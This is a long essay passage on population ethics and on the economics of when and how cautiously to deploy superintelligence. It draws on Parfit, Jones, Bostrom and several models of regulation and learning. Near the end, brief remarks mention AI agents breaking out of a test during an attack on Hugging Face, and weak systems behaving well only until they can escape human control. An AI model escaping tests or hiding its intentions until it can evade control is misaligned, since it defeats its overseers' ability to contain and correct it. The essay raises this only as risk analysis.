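The best-known objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem, which arises because large choices today affect who will be born. A new policy changes whom people meet and when they conceive, and a different egg and sperm make a different person. Parfit imagines a society that chooses between conserving its resources and depleting them. Depletion makes life slightly better for a time and much worse for later generations. But those later people would never have been born if the society had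 conserved. If their lives are still worth living, depletion is worse for no one, though it seems plainly wrong.

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit contrasts depletion with a choice that does not affect who is born. A technician is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks radiation that kills or injures thousands. We can assume that the same people would have been born if he had checked, so he has harmed them in the ordinary sense. If depletion seems wrong for much the same reason as his laziness, then it can't matter very much whether the victims of a choice would have existed without it.

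Defenders of a person-affecting view can respond to the non-identity problem by matching each member of the smaller population with someone in the larger one, even if they are different people, and asking which of the two is better off. On this "wide" view, depletion is wrong. But the absence of future generations can still count as no loss, because extinction leaves nobody to match them with. The non-identity problem therefore refutes a narrow version of the view but does not prove that more happy people make the world better.

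John Broome, another philosopher, raised a difficulty for neutrality. Suppose that adding Ana, who would have a good life, leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Adding her with an even better life should do the same. The two worlds that contain Ana must then be equally good, but the one in which she is better off is clearly better. A defender of neutrality can avoid this contradiction by saying that worlds with and without Ana are not comparable in value. In that case future people cannot be assigned any number in the loss L in the decision rule, including zero.

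Unhappy lives are also a problem for neutrality. Most people think it would be bad to create someone who would be miserable their whole life. If miserable lives count against a future and happy lives count for nothing, then any long future is worse than an empty one, because some of the people in it will be miserable. A defender of neutrality must either accept that conclusion or explain how happy lives can make up for miserable ones without adding any value of their own.

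The total view has an equally awkward implication. Parfit, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, compares a population A with a larger population B whose members have lives more than half as good. Suppose that A has 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and that B has 20 billion with 60 each. B is better on the total view because its total is 1.2 trillion and A's is 1 trillion. Repeating the step leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than A. Two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, for example, have twice A's total. Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit’s Puzzle*, traces this conclusion to the assumption that the value of a state of affairs is simply the total quantity of whatever makes life worth living.

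One way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to limit how much value extra happy people can add. Parfit rejects this because nobody wants to put a similar limit on the badness of extra suffering. If a world where nearly everyone is happy and a few people suffer terribly grew without changing those proportions, the value of its happiness would level off while the badness of its suffering kept growing. At some size, the world would become bad overall. Parfit hoped for a "Theory X" that would solve the non-identity problem and avoid the repugnant conclusion, but he admitted he had not found it.

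The repugnant conclusion is a stronger objection to the total view as a complete theory than to the claim that extinction would be a vast loss. A person can deny that two trillion barely tolerable lives are better than 10 billion excellent ones and still think that another 10 billion excellent lives would be good. That weaker belief is enough to imply that the end of humanity would be much worse than the deaths it involves.

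### What each view implies about extinction

Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* surveys how theories of population ethics evaluate extinction. The theories differ on how bad extinction would be and on whether it would be worse the more people would otherwise have lived in the future.

| View | What extinction costs, apart from the harm to people alive now |
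|---|---|
| Total view | All the wellbeing that future people would have had, however many there are |
| Critical-level view: a new life adds value only above some threshold of wellbeing | The amount by which future lives would exceed the threshold; extinction is a gain if they would mostly fall below it |
| Average view: what matters is average wellbeing | Any rise in the average that future people would have brought about |
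| Person-affecting view with neutrality | Nothing |
| Neutrality about happy lives but not miserable ones | Nothing, and it prevents future misery |

On the average view, the loss from extinction could be large, but it would barely grow with the number of future people once they far outnumbered everyone so far. If everyone so far had a wellbeing of 5 and everyone in future would have 8, extinction would prevent a rise of nearly 3 points in average wellbeing, whether 10¹⁶ or 10²⁴ people were to come.

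Every theory faces serious objections. *Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) describes several theorems proving that, for various lists of principles that all seem compelling, no theory can satisfy every principle on the list. Anyone who chooses a theory must therefore decide which intuition to give up, so a repugnant implication is not enough to refute the total view or any of its rivals.

A catastrophe caused by superintelligence might not leave the universe empty. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI in control could settle the galaxy in pursuit of its own goals and run a huge population of conscious digital minds. On most theories, including wide person-affecting ones, it matters how well those minds would live, since a large population would exist either way. This gives people who are neutral about extinction a reason to care about the far future. On the total view, the end of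 humanity would not necessarily mean the loss of all future value. If the AI's minds were happy, their wellbeing would count in full, and L would be smaller.

Someone who accepts the total view may still doubt that it settles what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when so much is at stake, any plausible morality requires people to give great weight to the better outcome. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. He also uses the non-identity problem to argue separately against inferring what people ought to do from what would be best for the far future. If a choice makes the future worse but is worse for no particular person, nobody in that future can complain that it harmed them. A future might then be much better without anyone today having a duty to bring it about.

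### Deciding while unsure which view is right

Few people should be certain of any of these theories, because the objections to them are serious. One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and choose the option with the highest expected value, using one's degree of belief in each theory as its probability. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method leads people towards the options that are best according to the total and critical-level views, even if they think those views are probably false.

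Suppose that waiting ten years would lower the catastrophe probability by one percentage point, and that a successful launch would have prevented all deaths in the meantime. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day, waiting costs about 620 million lives. It also saves 1 percent of the 8 billion people alive, or 80 million expected lives. On a person-affecting view, waiting is therefore worse by about 540 million lives. On the total view, with 10¹⁶ people to come, it is better by about 10¹⁴. If c is a person's degree of belief in the total view, and they give the rest to the person-affecting view, they should wait if

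c × 10¹⁴ > (1 − c) × 540,000,000.

This is true whenever c is above about 1 in 185,000, so someone who was 99.9 percent sure that future people add nothing would still have to act as though they add something.

The calculation assumes that one life on the total view is worth one life on the person-affecting view, which is natural because both theories place the same value on saving someone who already exists. But a person could instead scale the theories so that the decision has equal stakes under each. In that case, someone who was 99 percent confident in the person-affecting view would launch now. They would also launch now if they simply followed the theory they found most credible. A flaw in that rule is that a person who gave one theory 40 percent and two others 30 percent each would have to follow the first, even if doing so would be a disaster under both of the others.

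Weighting theories by credence favors caution about extinction, but it would also require a person with 1 percent confidence in the total view to trade 10 billion excellent lives for a large enough number of lives barely worth living. People who find that unacceptable have a reason to distrust the method, just as they might distrust a calculation in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs everything else.

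The stakes also grow with the population under some theories other than the total view. Suppose that 1 percent of the 10¹⁶ future lives would be miserable. Under a theory that counts only misery, an empty future would be better because it would avoid those 10¹⁴ miserable lives. If a miserable life is as bad as a happy life is good, this theory would need about 100 times as much credence as the total view to offset it. If each miserable life counts as 100 times as bad under this theory, about equal credence would be enough.

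## Does caution still follow if only people alive today count?

On a person-affecting view, people who will never exist lose nothing from extinction, but about 8 billion living people would still die. Economists who count only those 8 billion have found that the danger from AI justifies spending heavily on safety. It is less clear whether the danger also justifies delaying superintelligence, because the people who would die in a failed launch are the same people a successful launch could save from disease and old age.

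### Paying to lower the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans cut back so much activity in response that the country lost nearly 4 percent of its GDP. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount. But many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19, so a similar effort might be worthwhile.

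US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of average GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger lay 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread this cost over that time by paying 5 to 10 percent of their income each year. Paying so much makes sense only if the money would remove the risk, so Jones's model accounts for how effective the spending is.

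In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and more spending on safety lowers the chance of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. They should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would have done as consumption. At that point,

safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years, measured in years of current consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

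Jones first uses numbers that he regards as lower bounds. If the risk is 1 percent, and raising safety spending by 1 percent lowers it by only a hundredth of a percent of its size, then

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018.

People should therefore spend at least 1.8 percent of GDP on safety, or roughly $500 billion a year in the United States.

The full model gives a much higher figure. Its baseline is again a 1 percent risk. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The figure is higher mainly because effectiveness at this level of spending is about 0.28, far above the 0.01 in the first calculation. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

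| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count for as much as one generation the size of today's | 29.5% |

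Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he varied the risk between 0 and 2 percent, along with the other uncertain numbers. Average spending was 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. When he raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. The median answer in AI Impacts' fourth survey was 10 percent, so many AI researchers would consider even this range too low.

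In a third of the original simulations, however, it was best to spend nothing. This happens when the first dollar spent on safety brings less than a dollar of benefit. In the baseline, the first dollar brings about three dollars of benefit. It would bring only 30 cents if the risk started at 0.1 percent, and 60 cents if spending were five times less effective. Nobody knows how much safety research lowers the risk, so a sceptic could accept Jones's reasoning and still recommend spending nothing, but only by believing that the risk is tiny, that money can do little to reduce it, or some combination of the two.

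As Jones notes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums to prevent existential catastrophes even if future generations get no weight. For example, a programme that lowered by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans would save 340,000 expected lives. At $10 million per life, the US government could justify paying up to $3.4 trillion for it. That sum leaves out people in other countries, who make up 96 percent of those the programme would protect. Because other countries would benefit without paying, every government has a reason to let another government pay.

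### Risking lives for faster growth

A society could spend 15 percent of its GDP on safety and still launch a superintelligence as soon as it could. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much risk people should accept if AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone at the start. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and on whether AI would also help them live longer.

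A simplified calculation shows why. The numbers are round ones chosen for illustration, and they are not Jones's estimates. Suppose that the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it. People discount each later year by 2 percent, half because they might be dead by then and half out of impatience. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, economists call this logarithmic utility, and we can set the value of a year of life at 6 + ln c. The value of the whole future, with growth at a rate g, is then

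6 / 0.02 + g / 0.02².

That comes to 350 without AI and 550 with it. People should accept the gamble if the risk is below 1 − 350/550, or about 36 percent.

If extra consumption loses its value faster, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 2 percent. Suppose a year is worth 6.5 − 1/(2c²). It is still worth 6 at today's level of consumption, but never more than 6.5, however rich people become. The value of the future is then about 317 without AI and 323 with it. The acceptable risk is low because people who already live comfortably would gain little from more consumption, but would lose the rest of their lives in a catastrophe.

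If AI also halves the death rate, the yearly discount falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. The value of the future with AI rises to about 431, and the acceptable risk goes back up to about 27 percent. Extra consumption adds very little to the life of someone who already has plenty, but an extra year of good health is worth about as much as the year before it. A selfish case for haste therefore depends much more on medical progress than on economic growth. Jones's 2024 paper finds that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, a result he calls surprising.

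### The comparison with surgery

In Bostrom's simplest model, longer life is the only benefit, and a risk of catastrophe of up to 97 percent is acceptable. Bostrom compares developing AI to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient could die on the operating table. Without the operation, the risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and the disease will eventually kill them. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

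To estimate that people have 40 years left without superintelligence, Bostrom subtracts the median age worldwide (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounds the result. His estimate of 1,400 years after a successful launch assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's death rate at about 0.07 percent a year, which gives 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97 to 98.6 percent.

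The calculation assumes that everyone would get the treatment. One reader objected to Bostrom that the rich might keep it for themselves. If only one person in a hundred got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97 to about 25 percent. The other ninety-nine would have no reason to accept any risk for the sake of a longer life.

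Another reader pointed out that death is the worst outcome in the model. An AI that served a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Counting that outcome raises L in the decision rule, even for people who care only about themselves. On the other hand, Bostrom's 97 percent refers only to the chance that everyone dies. If some people would survive a launch that went wrong and have lives worth living, an even higher chance of its going wrong would be acceptable.

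### How long to wait

People could also delay superintelligence, as a patient might postpone an operation until surgeons are better at it. To work out how long they should wait, Bostrom assumes that the probability of catastrophe, P, falls as safety research advances. Let the yearly chance of dying be m0 = 1/40 (2.5 percent) without superintelligence and m1 = 1/1,400 (about 0.07 percent) after a successful launch.

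Suppose everyone waits one more year. They live through that year, and if P falls by an amount ΔP, they also gain ΔP × 1,400 years of life expectancy. But a fraction m0 of them will die during the year, and each of those people loses (1 − P) × 1,400 expected years. Waiting is worthwhile if

1 + 1,400 × ΔP > 1,400 × m0 × (1 − P).

Dividing by 1,400 gives a stopping rule. People should wait as long as

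ΔP > m0 × (1 − P) − m1.

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it falls by 5 percentage points in the first year. The right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.5 − 0.0007, or about 1.2 percentage points, so waiting is better. Each year the risk falls by less, and a successful launch becomes more likely, which makes dying beforehand a greater loss. The best time to launch is after about 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6 percent and both sides equal just under 2 percentage points a year. About a fifth of the people alive at the start will have died by then, but the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch will have risen from 50 to 64 percent.

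This is a long delay, but a risk of nearly 19 percent is far higher than most people who worry about AI would accept. The rule also implies that if the risk starts below 18.6 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch at once. The median respondent to AI Impacts' fourth survey, who put the risk at 10 percent, would then have no reason to wait. If safety research could halve the risk every year, the same respondent should wait about a year and a half. If it could lower the risk by only 1 percent a year, launching at once would be best even at a risk of 69 percent. Under this rule, slow progress on safety favours launching sooner, because most people who wait for a safer launch will die before it comes.

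### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. Each column in the table below adds one assumption to those in the columns to its left.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Length of life only | Later years discounted by 3% a year | Life twice as good after launch | Mild risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
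| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, falling by 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away, while the danger is immediate. The wait is shorter if life would be better after the launch, because people go without that improvement each year they wait.

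Risk aversion lengthens the wait further. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even though their expected years would stay the same. With the degree of risk aversion Bostrom takes from health economics studies, a person would want about a 60 percent chance of winning before accepting. This person would value a guaranteed 1,400-year life about 14 times as much as a 40-year life, instead of 35 times. In a simple choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to about 93 percent. Risk aversion has much less effect here than in the model of economic growth because Bostrom assumes that the value of extra years declines slowly.

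Someone who rejects that assumption will reach a different answer. Bostrom discusses the view that a human life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. On this view, a successful launch offers much less and young people risk losing most of a normal life, so the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem to have little value today because old age brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is evidence that old people want to go on living, but it is little help in judging whether the thousandth year of a life would be worth as much as the seventieth.

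### Who is waiting, and when to pause

An average of 40 remaining years also hides a conflict of interest between people with more and less time left. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under the stopping rule is nearly 13 years for a person with 60 years to live, but only four months for a person with 10. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. Many economists and philosophers give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and he thinks doing so here would usually favour an earlier launch.

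Better medicine could make everyone more willing to wait. If ordinary medical research lowered the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400, the right-hand side of the stopping rule would be negative, so people who cared only about the length of their lives should wait as long as the danger kept falling. Some readers complained that Bostrom had modelled such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it was. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason for a longer delay, but said it has been slow so far.

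The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, such a system is ten years away, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until the system arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, at 25 percent for the following year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent and nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause after arrival lasts a little under four months. If people could have the system immediately, they should build it and then pause for about 1.3 years, which would let them launch almost nine years earlier than they otherwise could.

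Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It recommends caution only at the last stage, and it assumes that developers who have hurried to build a superintelligence will be willing and able to stop before using it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work towards less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

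### The same sum for humanity's survival

Bostrom left the question of when to launch for the sake of humanity's survival to future work. His stopping rule can be adapted to answer it. What matters now is the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause while it waits, so this takes the place of m0. Assume for illustration that this chance is 0.1 percent a year, and that a successful launch removes all later risk of extinction, so that m1 is zero. People should then wait as long as

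ΔP > 0.001 × (1 − P).

If the risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from 9.4 to about 38 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 percent to about 1 percent. Binder reached this rule in 2021 in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

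The two launch dates serve different people, as the following illustrative figures show.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Average chance that a person alive today sees a successful launch | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9.4 years | 18.6% | 64% | 81% |
| After 37.7 years | 0.9% | 39% | 95% |

Waiting 38 years instead of 9 gives humanity a much better chance of surviving, but a quarter of the people alive today would lose their chance of a very long life. If only the life expectancy of people alive today counts, the 38-year wait is worse than even an immediate launch with a 50 percent risk.

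The disagreement is just as sharp when the starting risk is lower. At 10 percent, people who care only about those alive today should launch at once, while people who care about humanity's survival should wait about 22 years, even if both groups accept the same survey, rate of progress on safety and mathematics.

The 38-year wait depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is the level of background risk. If it were 1 percent a year, the best wait would fall to about 17 years, and the launch would carry a risk of nearly 9 percent. If it were 0.01 percent a year, the best wait would be about 60 years. The second assumption is that safety research will keep removing a tenth of the remaining danger every year for decades, although the easiest problems will probably be solved first. If progress stopped after ten years, waiting any longer would only expose humanity to other dangers.

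### Is length of life the right standard?

Many of Bostrom's critics accept his arithmetic but reject his choice of what to measure. Häggström finds it striking that a philosopher known for his concern about the far future should consider only people alive now, and mostly their wellbeing rather than their preferences. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI for a chance to live to 1,000. An advocate of the model could reply that these people are confused about what is good for them. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism, and he will not support it when it means accepting a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

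Bostrom replied to similar criticism online that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethical view and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments behave more like people who care about their present citizens than like people who care equally about everyone who might ever live. One critic answered that governments can care less about future people without being indifferent to human extinction, and that the paper's argument depends on that indifference. The critic seems right, because a small degree of belief in the total view can outweigh a large degree of belief in the person-affecting view, as the last section showed. Someone who holds a mixture of the two therefore cannot simply adopt the launch dates that one of them recommends.

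Another objection is that people alive today care about what happens after their deaths. They want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue. In the paper, Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old may want to delay the launch for their grandchildren while the young may want to hurry it for their grandparents. That argument works for relatives who are already alive, but not for the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom agreed would need a separate analysis.

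One reader calculated how long a launch could be delayed if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity safer. If the risk begins at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people maximize their own life expectancy, at 1,120 years, by launching after eight months. Accepting 1,008 years instead allows a delay of 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19 to about 6 percent. In every case the reader tried, giving up a tenth of life expectancy allowed a delay of at least four years. Life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so even a modest concern for humanity's future is enough to justify a good deal of caution.

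Whether people have that much concern is disputed. Another commenter pointed out that birth rates are falling worldwide and that voters spend little on the distant future, and concluded that most people care mainly about themselves and their families. But a person might do little for future generations because nothing they could do would help much. Giving up 112 of 1,120 years to cut the risk of extinction by two thirds is a much better offer than any voters or parents have ever had.

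### Killing 97 percent of people for certain

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that P can stand for the share of the population expected to die. A hypothetical machine would certainly kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3 percent a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Beforehand, each person would have the same 3 percent chance of a very long life as in a launch with a 97 percent risk of killing everyone, so the simple model treats the two choices as equal. The machine would horrify most people, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to the launch, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. So if the machine is unacceptable, the launch is too.

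Bostrom answered that his simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise despite a 97 percent risk, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models include considerations that the simple one leaves out. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even when the outcomes are equally good. Some people also object to unequal outcomes, and the machine would give a few people enormously long lives and kill the rest, while a failed launch would affect everyone alike.

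The first part of this answer is sound, but accepting it means granting that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. A consequentialist who judges acts only by how good their outcomes are cannot appeal to the distinction between killing people and allowing them to die. Such a consequentialist can appeal to equality, but only by holding that it is better for everyone to die than for 3 percent to survive, which few egalitarians would accept.

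The objection does not depend on the number 97. A machine that killed 5 percent of people at random would kill 400 million, and the other 95 percent would live for centuries. Most of those who reject the first machine would probably reject this one too. They object to killing some people for the benefit of others, and would still object if everyone agreed that the risk of a launch was low.

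## What is gained by waiting when the mistake cannot be undone?

Bostrom derives his launch dates by assuming that safety research lowers the danger on a schedule known in advance. But nobody knows how dangerous a superintelligence would be, and a delay may also help people find out. That can make waiting worthwhile even if the danger never falls, because a society that waits can still launch later, but launching a lethal system cannot be undone. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

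### The dam and the valley

The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that when better information is coming, a planner who only compares today's expected values will choose the irreversible option too often.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now, or leave it alone for one period and then decide. The dam is worth 50 in each of two periods. The intact valley is worth either 20 or 70 in each period, with equal probability, and biologists will know which by the end of the first period. The intact valley is worth 45 a period on average, so building now, with a total value of 100, looks better than preserving the valley for both periods, with an expected total of 90.

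If the government waits, it can expect 45 from the valley in the first period. In the second, it builds the dam if the valley turns out to be worth only 20, and otherwise keeps the valley. It then gets either 50 or 70, an average of 60. The expected total is 105, so waiting is better than building now, even though the dam is worth more than the valley's expected value in both periods.

A government that waited and learned nothing would build the dam in the second period and end up with 95. The information therefore adds 10, more than the 5 the government gives up by leaving the valley undammed for one period. This result depends on the dam being permanent. If the government could remove it and recover the valley without loss, it should build now and reconsider later, for a total of 110. The result also depends on how much the government loses by waiting. If the dam were worth 60 a period,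 the government would lose 15 by waiting and the information would add only 5, so it should build at once. Unlike most precautionary principles, option value does not require any special fear of the worst outcome.

The same reasoning applies to the decision rule for superintelligence. Suppose that the catastrophe probability is 10 percent and that the loss L would be five times the gain B. Launching now has an expected value of 0.9B − 0.5B, or 0.4B. Now suppose that ten years of testing would expose a lethal system four times out of five and never raise a false alarm, and that the delay would cost a fifth of the gain. The expected value of waiting is

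0.9 × 0.8B − 0.1 × 0.2 × 5B = 0.62B.

Waiting is better by more than half, although the ten years did nothing to make the system safer.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Whether a delay brings any information depends on how people learn about the danger. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn simply as time passes. Its model economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, people start out believing there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Their estimate falls to about 8 percent after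 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40.

A sector should switch when

extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × cost of being stuck.

The safest sectors pass this test first and the most dangerous ones last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

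Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume the harm grows along with the technology's capabilities. In the most dangerous sector, the yearly harm after a disaster is five times the sector's output. The harm from being stuck from the outset would equal about 340 years of that sector's current output with the slower-growing technology and about 2,050 years with the faster one. The second figure is so large because the faster technology grows at 3.8 percent a year while people discount the future at 4 percent. The weight of the yearly harm therefore shrinks by only about 0.2 percent a year, and after 300 years it is still more than half of what it was at the start. When the harm is smaller than a sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

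Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches a different conclusion because in his model harms come to light only through use, and wider use makes people more likely to notice them. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but also does harm of 30 in each if it turns out to be dangerous. If people could learn nothing, they should adopt it only if the chance of danger were below one third. If they can learn by using it and can stop at any time, they should adopt it everywhere at any chance up to one half. At 40 percent, they expect to lose 2 in the first period, but they then know whether it is dangerous. They continue only if it is safe, which gives an expected gain of 0.6 × 10, or 6, in the second period.

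If people cannot stop using a technology once they start, a partial trial is often best. At a 25 percent chance of danger, people who can learn from use should start with three quarters of the technology's possible uses, while people who could learn nothing would adopt it everywhere. At 35 percent, those who can learn should start with a little under half, while those who could learn nothing would refuse it altogether. The table shows the general pattern Gans finds, compared with a world in which nobody learns.

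| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if they would otherwise have accepted the technology; faster, in some cases, if they would have refused it |
| In the laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if they would otherwise have accepted it; no change if they would have refused it |

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption belongs in the bottom row, because their planner learns without using the technology. Gans doubts that laboratories can find every harm. For example, a new social media algorithm could look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once millions use it.

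Both models concern harms that society survives, such as disinformation and job losses. Gans's case for speed fails when the first clear sign of harm is the catastrophe itself, because people can use what they learn in the first period only if there is a second period. People can safely learn about superintelligence by using AI only if the behaviour of weaker systems indicates what stronger ones will do. Sometimes it does. Developers learned from the attack on Hugging Face that their agents would break out of a test, and they could hardly have learned this without running such agents. But a system too weak to escape human control might behave well for that reason alone, and years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence about a system strong enough to escape.

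Testing under restrictions is a middle course. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a "sandbox". The regulator then uses the test results to decide whether the algorithm should be released or withdrawn. This would help with superintelligence only if the sandbox could contain it.

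### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People probably learn both by scaling up a technology and by waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both. In its model, scaling up reveals the technology's effects but cannot be undone, while waiting reveals more but delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. The firm in charge knows at least as much as the regulator, but it either gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure.

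Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit. The limit caps how far the firm may scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. The firm may go slower than the cap allows, but will do so only if it thinks holding back is worthwhile. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society also gains when the firm holds back. They also show that, among rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive limit gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

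They leave open where the limit should be. They thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator following their rule might well have tightened the limit after the attack.

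### Danger from standing still and danger from moving on

Once a developer has a dangerous system, standing still is dangerous too, although holding back is safe in these models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger using the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. State hazard comes from operating a system of a given capability, and it builds up with every month the system runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows, and it builds up with every gain in capability. Gan compares them to mountaineering, where each day spent high up carries a risk and so does each stretch climbed.

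In the model,

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. A lab that slows down still climbs the same distance, so its total step hazard stays the same, but it spends longer at each level and builds up more state hazard. In Gan's main scenario, limiting capability research so that development takes a year longer raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

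A complete pause early on is an exception, because computing power keeps growing while the lab waits, and the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. In the scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if nobody learns anything, though this assumes that rapid progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress.

Apart from this effect of growing computing power, a month of waiting reduces the total danger if

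knowledge gained that month × hazard still ahead > hazard of standing still.

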